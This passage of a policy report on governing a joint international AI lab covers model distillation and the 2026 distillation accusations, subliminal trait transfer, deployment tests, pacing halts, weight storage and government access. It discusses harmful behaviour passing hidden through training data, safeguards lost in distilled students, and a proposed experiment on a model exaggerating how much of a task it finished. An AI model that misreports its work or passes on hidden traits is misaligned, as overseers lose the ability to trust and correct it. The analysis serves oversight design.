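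|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The starting scores are so low that part of the gain probably comes from learning the test's answer format. On MATH, training on questions and answers alone produced most of the gain. Training on summaries of the reasoning helped the student model less than training on the full text, but it still helped, so a lab that published only summaries would pass on some of the ability.

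*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found much larger losses on hard problems. With many attempts at each GSM8K problem, distilled students of every size came close to the teacher. On AIME 2026, students with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion weights reached at most a tenth of the teacher's single-attempt score when both reasoned at length. In all 27 comparisons, students did worse with one attempt after distillation than with many attempts before it. Distillation therefore seems mostly to have made these students more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

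The choice of teacher also matters. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used two teachers with 8 billion weights each to train students with under a billion. The reasoning teacher's student scored 75.1 for summary quality, about 18 points more than the other student, which did no better than an untrained one. A third teacher's student was best at classifying text but slightly worse at summaries. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), distillation improved most students, but on some tasks at least one did worse than before.

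These students are very small. A company or government would probably train one much closer to the teacher in size, so the results for R1's larger students are a better guide to what such a student could do. However, those results cover an older teacher and mostly tasks whose answers a program can check.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that a student can match its teacher on a benchmark and still lack abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Claude's safeguards also don't transfer to the student, while distillation can help it acquire dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the training data hardly mentions those subjects. Anthropic bases this on its own research, gives no figures, and has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation. If the finding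 is right, removing virology from a dataset would not make the dataset safe to publish.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering may also fail to remove a teacher's preferences and attitudes. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any trace of the trait from the lists, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time after it.

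VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning* reports that the effect also appeared with code and written reasoning, and that models passed on harmful behaviour as well as a liking for animals. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student came from different base models. That limit offers little protection inside a joint lab, because the blocked model and an approved one could be versions of the same pretrained model.

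The cause is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. If so, a lab might avoid the problem by fine-tuning the whole model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test the explanation there. The experiments tested the transfer of traits, not skills, so they don't show that lists of numbers could teach a model virology.

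### The 2026 distillation accusations

In 2026, American companies repeatedly accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

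Anthropic said it identified the three companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

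The scale varied widely. DeepSeek's share in February was about 150,000 exchanges, less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train R1's students. That is very small for training a language model, according to the newsletter Interconnects. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and given counts for five. The counts total about 190 million exchanges over periods of different lengths, including 151 million by Alibaba between May and July. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Restricted access may have protected those models, though Anthropic could have missed some attempts.

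The US government supported the accusations the same month. In a joint advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their AI development. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's release in August 2025, about seven months after R1. At most, DeepSeek could have used it for later versions.

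Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, became the main point of dispute. 李 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, a Chinese press report, that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that the model was a distilled copy and credited a new architecture. According to the same report, OpenAI's Dean Ball, who criticised the model's release, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers also objected that the accusers had shown no evidence.

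On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, and said people working for Moonshot were behind a core part of the activity. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons.

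China's commerce ministry had already rejected the American accusations as groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a common and neutral technique and says that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Chinese research also provides some evidence against the Chinese companies. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that Qwen-Max could identify itself as Claude and that DeepSeek-V3 could name OpenAI as its creator. These answers are weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because a model could also learn them from chatbot conversations on the public web.

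Anthropic has fairly specific evidence that companies collected Claude's outputs, but it is much harder to tell how much those companies' models improved as a result. Nobody has published a comparison of an accused company's model with and without the disputed data, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure the improvement.

### Nuclear and export rules on derived products

Drafters need a derivation test to determine how far a deployment rule extends to things people make with a blocked model. If the rule covers every output, publishing a proof the model wrote takes seven votes, but if it covers none, a company can train a student model on a published dataset of the blocked model's outputs without any deployment vote. Nuclear and export law offer two precedents.

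The US Atomic Energy Act, available on GovInfo, requires a country that receives American nuclear equipment under a cooperation agreement to guarantee safeguards on the supplied items and on all special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) "used in or produced through the use of" them. Such duties can continue through several steps. Congressional Research Service (2014) describes an agreement on bringing centrifuge technology into the United States that requires peaceful use of the material the technology produces and of any special nuclear material later produced with that material. But the safeguards don't cover the electricity from a supplied reactor, because nobody can make a bomb out of it.

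The foreign direct product rule, part of US export controls, usually has a shorter reach. It covers certain foreign-made goods if they are the immediate product of specified American technology or software. It can also cover goods from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The type of product, the buyer and the destination can affect whether the exporter needs a licence. In 2020, the United States used the rule to restrict the Chinese company Huawei's purchases of chips made abroad with American tools.

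In a joint lab, a simple version of the direct product test would cover a dataset that the blocked model wrote but not a student model trained on that dataset, because the student is one step further away. Extending the test to products any number of steps away would close this gap but cover far too much. Labs often train new models on data from old ones, so after a few generations every paper and program from the lab might count as a product of the blocked model, and three members could block the publication of any of them.

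A third test would copy the nuclear distinction between plutonium and electricity. It would follow the chain of products however long it is, but only through those that pass on the ability the members withheld.

| Product of a blocked model | Direct products only | Every later product | Products that pass on the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper containing a proof | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
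| Dataset of a million worked solutions | Covered | Covered | Covered if students gain the ability |
| Approved model trained further on the dataset | Not covered | Covered | Covered if it gains the ability |

The direct product test gives the worst result here, because it covers the proof and misses the distilled model.

### Applying the third test

A proof gives readers one result, but they can't use it to get the next proof from the model. A paper could still be dangerous because of its subject, such as how to make a virus more infectious, but it would be just as dangerous if a person had discovered the method. US law similarly doesn't require a cooperation agreement for sharing nuclear information unless it is "restricted data", a category that includes the design of atomic weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2024). A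 lab could check papers for dangerous content without asking which model helped to write them. US export controls broadly exempt published information, but the same exemption here would be too wide, because the lab could then publish the dataset as well.

Evaluators could test the dataset by training a reference model with and without it and comparing the scores. Suppose the charter required a deployment vote for any dataset that added more than five points. In *The Distillation Game*, training on Gemini's reasoning added 48 points on GSM8K compared with training on questions and answers alone, but less than one point on MATH. The lab could therefore control whether a vote was required by choosing the test. The charter would need a fixed set of tests, including some on biology and cybersecurity even for a mathematics dataset, in case Anthropic is right that dangerous abilities pass between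 subjects. It would also need to specify a fairly large reference model, because a very small one might fail to learn something that a company's model could.

A distilled model needs its own assessment. Members who refuse a powerful teacher could reasonably approve a student that keeps a tenth of its ability, so a refusal of the teacher shouldn't automatically cover the student. If the lab trains an approved model on the blocked model's data, the earlier approval shouldn't automatically cover the updated version, which may have new abilities and, if the two models share a base, some of the teacher's traits.

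Each of these tests depends on knowing where the data came from. Inside the lab, engineers can record which model wrote each dataset and which models later trained on it. Once a dataset is public, the members would have the same problem as the American companies, which can count exchanges on their own servers but can't inspect a rival's training run. So the charter would have to require the test before the data leaves the lab.

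## Weights, checkpoints and safety research during a halt

During a halt on training, the lab keeps its staff, its chips and all its saved models. The members have to decide what to do with the stored weights and whether safety researchers may keep changing them. No group of states has faced this decision, but Anthropic held back parts of its own work in November 2026 and explained in some detail what it was doing.

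### Anthropic's four restrictions

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a possible federal law and listed steps the company had already taken voluntarily. One was to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to make its weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Its current models stayed on sale. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

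Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Safety and security work can use the model from the first day (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter post *AI*). Parekh adds that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

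The other two restrictions concern use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

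| Measure | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first training run of the next generation | Post-training, small experiments, sales and internal use of existing models |
| 14-day wait | Capability research with the newest model | Safety work with that model, capability research with older ones |
| Pause in general release | Offering new frontier models to the public | Internal use and perhaps access for selected partners |
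| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one model by staff | Testing and limited use of that model |

Some of the press coverage merged these measures. Johnson begins by reporting that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also mentions a release, although the article describes a delay in training. The difference would matter in a joint lab because, under the example charter, four members could impose the pretraining delay, while three could block the release. The 14-day wait and the limited internal deployment are harder to classify because they restrict use by staff.

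None of the four measures stops Anthropic from fine-tuning its existing models or applying more reinforcement learning to them, but staff reassignments may slow that work. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were now following, including several of its most senior capability researchers. A charter that only lists forbidden activities would not cover such moves. Five members who disliked a halt could follow its wording and still move the lab's best researchers to whatever work it permitted.

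Whether the wait applies also depends on the purpose of the work. During the 14 days, agents on the new model may search Anthropic's servers for security flaws but may not write training code for a successor. Agents on the previous model can still write that code. A tool that detects faults in training runs would be hard to classify, because it could both catch dangerous behaviour and save capability researchers weeks of work.

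Read literally, the quoted rule doesn't cover a checkpoint from the middle of a training run, even one that is already better than any finished model, because the 14 days start when training ends. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend to use such checkpoints freely. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that would cover these checkpoints. Staff could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer filed its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single weight, so the auditor can identify the checkpoint without receiving it. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

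Under this proposal, the developer could continue training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang argues that a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and would let better methods accumulate during the pause for developers to apply all at once. Allowing further training is reasonable in a rule about use, but a joint lab that copied the definition into a halt would permit the training its members had voted to stop.

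### Amodei's proposed law

The law Amodei wants would apply to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei would add a waiting period and a power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). States could mostly set stricter rules.

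The legal waiting period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's, and a government agency could lengthen it. During that time, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei is trying to distinguish ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from a future in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

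Critics have estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives results from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
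| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the waits assume that companies apply a wait to each new model throughout the period of rapid progress. The model predicts that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day one. It uses the same forecasting model, so the two analyses aren't independent. Lifland also stresses that his medians come from wide ranges.

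Gould and Bostock say the delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model they have already deployed. Suppose a lab saves an improved checkpoint every week and has to wait 14 days before using each one. The newest checkpoint its researchers could use would always be between two and three weeks old. The wait would slow them only to the extent that this checkpoint is worse than the latest one, and the difference may be small.

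Häggström wants development to stop, and considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, in which case the 14-day waits would add 84 days. Lifland likes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy. He argues that the company also pushes its rivals to race by staying at the frontier to set an example.

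Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his point that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice. This answers the charge that Anthropic gives up nothing by delaying, but a delay can set a company back and still do little to slow the technology. Amodei has a stronger argument for the waiting period, which is that even a short one keeps a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. He also says that Anthropic may lengthen it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Lifland agrees that the practice is useful.

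### From one company to several states

The Anthropic managers who wrote the restrictions also run the teams that have to follow them. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, considers this a major advantage of a pause by one company, which can define capability research by its existing teams and projects. A pause agreed by several companies or countries needs a definition that suits all of them. Irving favours a conditional pause, in which the company moves staff to alignment and products, then resumes training if nobody else pauses.

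In a joint lab, five members might oppose the halt and still employ most of the engineers. They would have a reason to read every exemption broadly, whereas Anthropic's managers chose their limits and had less to gain by evading them. Anthropic's experience can show that a lab is able to delay pretraining while it continues to sell and test models, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a lab would obey a halt that most of its owners opposed.

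A company can also drop its own pledge, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with an earlier promise to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". States would face similar pressure from rivals outside the lab, but leaving or breaking a treaty could have diplomatic consequences that changing a company policy doesn't.

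The company's motives also differed from a government's. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but the delay didn't prevent it. A government that agreed to a halt would get no such reward, and might have to explain to voters why its expensive data centre was idle.

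### Keeping, sealing, dividing or deleting weights

Storing a model's weights is risky even when nobody runs the model. Following California law, a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June lists "storage" separately from development, use and deployment as an activity that could contribute to a catastrophe. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples takes up two terabytes. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 27 minutes.

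A checkpoint for resuming training is usually larger than the weights alone, because it includes running averages that the training program uses to set the size of each adjustment. With a common method, the full checkpoint would take about 12 terabytes. The members wouldn't gain much by deleting only these averages, since engineers can rebuild them by training cautiously for a short time.

The lab could keep the weights where they are, or seal them by encrypting them and moving them offline. It could also divide the power to unlock the weights among the members, or delete the weights.

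| Option | Time to restart training | Risk of theft | Value for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Hours | Highest | Full |
| Seal | Perhaps days | Lower while sealed | None until someone unlocks them |
| Divide | As long as members take to agree | Lowest while locked | Only for experiments that enough members support |
| Delete | As long as it takes to repeat the training | None if no copy survives | None |

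Keeping the weights makes a halt easy to end if the alarm turns out to be false, but it also lets the lab break the halt within hours. Even a company that prioritizes security has weaknesses to fix. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, although that number doesn't indicate how many could have exposed the weights. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

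Sealing trades some convenience for security, but somebody has to hold the key. If the lab's director holds it, the five members who want to resume may only have to persuade one person. Forethought's plan avoids this by splitting the key among the founders. Shamir's secret sharing is one standard way to do this. For nine members, a program picks a random polynomial *f* of degree five whose value at zero, *f*(0), is the key, and gives member *i* the value *f*(*i*). Any six values, the two-thirds that Forethought requires, determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while five values fit every possible key equally well.

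Under this arrangement, four members can keep a model locked by refusing to supply their shares. A halt under the example charter also takes four members, so the lock would enforce the halt physically. The lock wouldn't enforce the deployment rule, because deployment takes seven votes but six members could unlock the model. Requiring seven shares would fix that, but three members could then prevent any experiment on the model, even during normal work. Once the members unlock the weights, the lab's engineers could also make a copy that doesn't need the key.

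Deletion offers the most protection if it works, but it is the hardest option to reverse. Suppose a halt begins halfway through the successor's 100-day training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the lab deleted every checkpoint, it would lose 50 days of training. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, the lab could repeat the lost half after a one-year halt in about 17 days on the same chips. The protection would therefore weaken during a long halt, unless the halt also stopped research into better methods.

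The members also can't be sure that a deletion is complete. If one state secretly copied the weights before the vote, only that state would still have the model after the deletion. And if every halt meant deletion, four members could permanently destroy the work, so a charter should make deletion a separate decision with a higher threshold.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that researchers can learn from old models by comparing them with newer ones. The commitment doesn't cover every checkpoint from every run, and it doesn't require Anthropic to keep old models available to customers. A joint lab could similarly preserve a model without leaving it on the machines staff use each day.

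The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, preserves access to existing models. Its technical body needs at least a running copy of a model to test it, so sealing every checkpoint would interfere with its tests. Monitors would start by checking whether AI chips were running existing models or training new ones, though safety researchers often do both in the same week.

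### Why safety research is hard to separate from capability research

Some safety research only requires running a model. Researchers can test whether it lies, or study its internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. A halt on all training would not stop this work as long as the lab kept the weights unlocked.

Other safety questions can only be answered by training a model. To learn whether a training method makes a model more honest, researchers have to train a model with it. Sometimes they deliberately give a model a flaw and then test whether their methods can find or remove it. If they suspect that a flaw comes from pretraining, they may need to pretrain several small models on different data. All three kinds of work use the same software and chips as capabilities research.

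Safety research can also make models more capable. Fine-tuning on human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, serves both purposes. A model that was reliably truthful about its own mistakes would be safer and a better research assistant. Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to work on alignment, and a strict halt on all changes to weights would have prevented much of that work.

### An experiment that a strict halt would stop

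The subliminal learning experiment by Cloud and colleagues is a good test case. They found that lists of numbers generated by one model could pass on its preference for owls to another. A joint lab would have a practical reason to repeat the experiment before training an approved model on data from a blocked one, to check whether the data could pass on a fault that filters can't detect.

Suppose the researchers test whether number lists can pass on a model's tendency to exaggerate how much of a task it has finished. They create a teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the trillion-weight model on 5 million tokens of exaggerated progress reports. The teacher and an unchanged copy each write a million tokens of number lists, and a filter removes anything suspicious. The researchers then fine-tune two fresh copies of the original model, the students, one on each set of lists, for ten passes through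 the data. Both students attempt 1,000 tasks, using 10,000 tokens on each, and a program compares their progress reports with what they did. If the student trained on the teacher's lists exaggerates much more often than the other, the lists passed on the tendency.

To check whether the effect depends on a shared base model, the lab also pretrains two small models from different random starting weights and tries to pass the fault from one to the other. Each model has a billion weights and trains on 20 billion tokens of text.

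| Step | FLOP | Halt on pretraining | Halt on every weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the teacher | 3 × 10¹⁹ | Continues | Stops |
| Write the number lists | 4 × 10¹⁸ | Continues | Continues |
| Fine-tune the two students | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Continues | Stops |
| Test the students | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Continues | Nothing to test |
| Pretrain two small models | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | Stops | Stops |

The researchers could instruct the teacher to exaggerate instead of fine-tuning it, but they would still have to fine-tune the students, because the experiment is about what training does to a student. The steps in the table take about 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, less than a twentieth of what the MIRI draft leaves unrestricted for a single run. So the MIRI limits would allow the whole experiment, but a strict halt would stop it.

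### Carve-outs that would admit the experiment

A size-based exemption could allow any project that uses less than 10²¹ FLOP in total. The limit is easy to check and would allow every step, including the small pretraining runs, but it would also allow fine-tuning the trillion-weight model on about 170 million tokens of virology papers.

If the exemption instead covered training whose main purpose is to study or reduce risk, it would exclude most virology training and allow the experiment. But it might also allow reinforcement learning that makes agents more reliable over long tasks, which is arguably safety work but would certainly make them more useful too. Governments have faced the same problem with research exemptions for whaling and dangerous viruses. A narrower exemption for "safety fine-tuning" would exclude the two small pretraining runs, so the researchers couldn't test whether a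 shared base model matters.

The lab could also limit what happens to the new weights. Under an adaptation of annawang's proposal, researchers would file a hash of each new checkpoint with an auditor, run only the tests they had listed, and then seal or delete the altered copies. The exaggerating teacher would never be used for anything else, and no team could leave with an improved student. Researchers would therefore gain much less from falsely labelling their work as safety research. They could still learn something useful for capabilities, such as how to pass on good working habits through ordinary-looking data.

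Combining the size limit with restrictions on the new weights is probably the best choice for this experiment. The virology fine-tune would fit within the limit, but nobody could use the resulting model for other work. The combination would be too strict for some valuable safety work, such as the earlier plan to teach the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. That run would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, 60 times the limit, and the lab would want to keep the result.

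The same difficulty arises if the researchers find a way to remove the fault. Applying the fix to the lab's main model would change its weights again, and this time the lab would be using the result as well as studying it. annawang's proposal has an emergency exception that lets the auditor release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, after which a higher body confirms or revokes the decision. A halt could include a similar exception for repairing a model that was already causing harm. For a less urgent repair, the members would need to vote on whether the safer model was worth an exception to the halt.

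## Access for member governments

A government that part-owns the lab may ask to use a model before the members have voted to deploy it, or while a halt is in force. It could argue that it is only inspecting its own property, and the other members could respond that it is a customer and that giving it access is deployment. This classification matters more here than for any other activity, because a member with an owner's right of access would need no votes to use the model.

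Whether a halt stops a member government's access to a model, and whether that access counts as deployment, depends on what the government wants to do. It could test the model for dangers, read results that the lab's staff obtained with it, run it for state purposes, or hold a copy of the weights.

| Access | Example | What the other members can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluators check whether the model could help make a biological weapon | The tasks, the duration and who sees the findings |
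| Reading results | A ministry receives a list of flaws the model found in hospital software | Which results leave the lab |
| Running the model | An intelligence agency uses it to analyse foreign messages | Access itself, if the model stays on the lab's computers |
| Holding the weights | A defence ministry runs a copy in its own data centre | Almost nothing without that state's cooperation |

### Testing before release

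Governments already test commercial models before release. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart, AISI, jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. The companies took part voluntarily, and neither institute could block a release.

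A member government of a joint lab has a stronger claim to test a model than either institute, because it has to vote on the model. If only the lab's staff could run tests, governments considering blocking a deployment would have to trust the people whose work they were judging.

Cybersecurity is the area where testing a model is hardest to separate from using it. To learn whether a model can find unknown flaws in real software, evaluators have to let it look for some. If it succeeds, their government learns of a flaw that probably exists in the other members' networks too. Evaluators could use old software with known flaws instead, but they would learn less about the model. Alternatively, the charter could let them use current software and require them to report every flaw the model finds to all the members and to whoever maintains the software.

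Access can also expand quickly. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic briefed senior US officials on its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it. Anthropic announced a programme for defensive cybersecurity work with Mythos on 7 April 2026 and later gave government partners access. The court cites news reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency and NASA were already starting to use the model.

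### Models built for government

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the defence department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but can't affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't see the scores. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

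Governments can have practical reasons to want a separate version of a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. But members of a joint lab who approved a model with strong safeguards for public release might not have meant to approve a version without those safeguards for one another's armies.

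Once Anthropic has supplied a model for the department's systems, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down, so its usage policy binds the department only by contract. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before operational use, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests. A joint lab that handed over a copy would be in the same position. The members could avoid this by keeping the model on the lab's own computers, where they could log requests and cut off access, but an intelligence agency would then have to show its questions to staff from eight other countries.

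### The dispute between Anthropic and the defence department

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable to fight without human control, and argued that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

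On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation.

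The courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the company wasn't a supply-chain risk as defined in the law before it. The court also said that the Department of War is free to choose its AI supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a similar designation that the department had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings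 three times since 2018.

Both cases are about the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither ruling settles which uses a supplier may forbid. But the dispute is evidence of how a powerful state reacts to limits on military use. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, although the company was a contractor the department could replace. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would own 52% of the project and would probably be even less willing to let other members block its armed forces from using the model.

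### The EU's national-security exclusion

European law leaves military use to national governments. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. If a civilian hospital later uses an army's system, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

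This exclusion frees governments and their suppliers from the Act's duties without entitling a government to any particular model. But a joint lab that copied the wording into its charter would exempt national security from the deployment vote, which keeps unreleased models inside the lab. Every member's army and intelligence agencies would then have access to those models, while a hospital would still need seven votes.

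### Intelsat: no military services, but freedom to build elsewhere

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's plan, kept some military use out of its shared system. Its permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), took effect in 1973. The satellites were mainly for public services such as telephone calls and television. On request, Intelsat could also provide specialised services, including navigation, weather observation and space research, "other than for military purposes".

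Even a civilian specialised service needed authorisation from the Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote and substantive decisions needed two-thirds of the votes cast. The Assembly could authorise services one at a time or through general rules. If a service required new or modified satellites, the Assembly had to approve it before anyone began buying equipment.

The ban on military purposes appears only in the rules on specialised services. The treaty's definition of public services includes leased circuits and doesn't exclude any type of customer, so an army could argue that it may lease an ordinary telephone line. A lab's charter could similarly distinguish between soldiers who use a publicly released model to write letters and an army that wants a special version for choosing targets.

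Members could also build their own satellites. For most purposes they had to consult Intelsat first, mainly to avoid radio interference. For international public services, the consultation was also meant to avoid serious economic harm to the shared system. Intelsat had six months to respond and could only make recommendations. The treaty didn't apply to separate facilities "solely for national security purposes", and Forethought notes that armed forces set up their own systems.

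The same exemption would be much riskier in a joint lab. A state can build a military satellite without taking one of Intelsat's, but the easiest way to build a military AI model would be to copy the lab's weights and train them further. The exemption would also undermine any limit on members' own training, such as Forethought's 10²⁷ FLOP cap, because a state could avoid the limit by declaring that a model was for national security. Only the richest members could afford to use the exemption.

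### Galileo: each member chooses its own users

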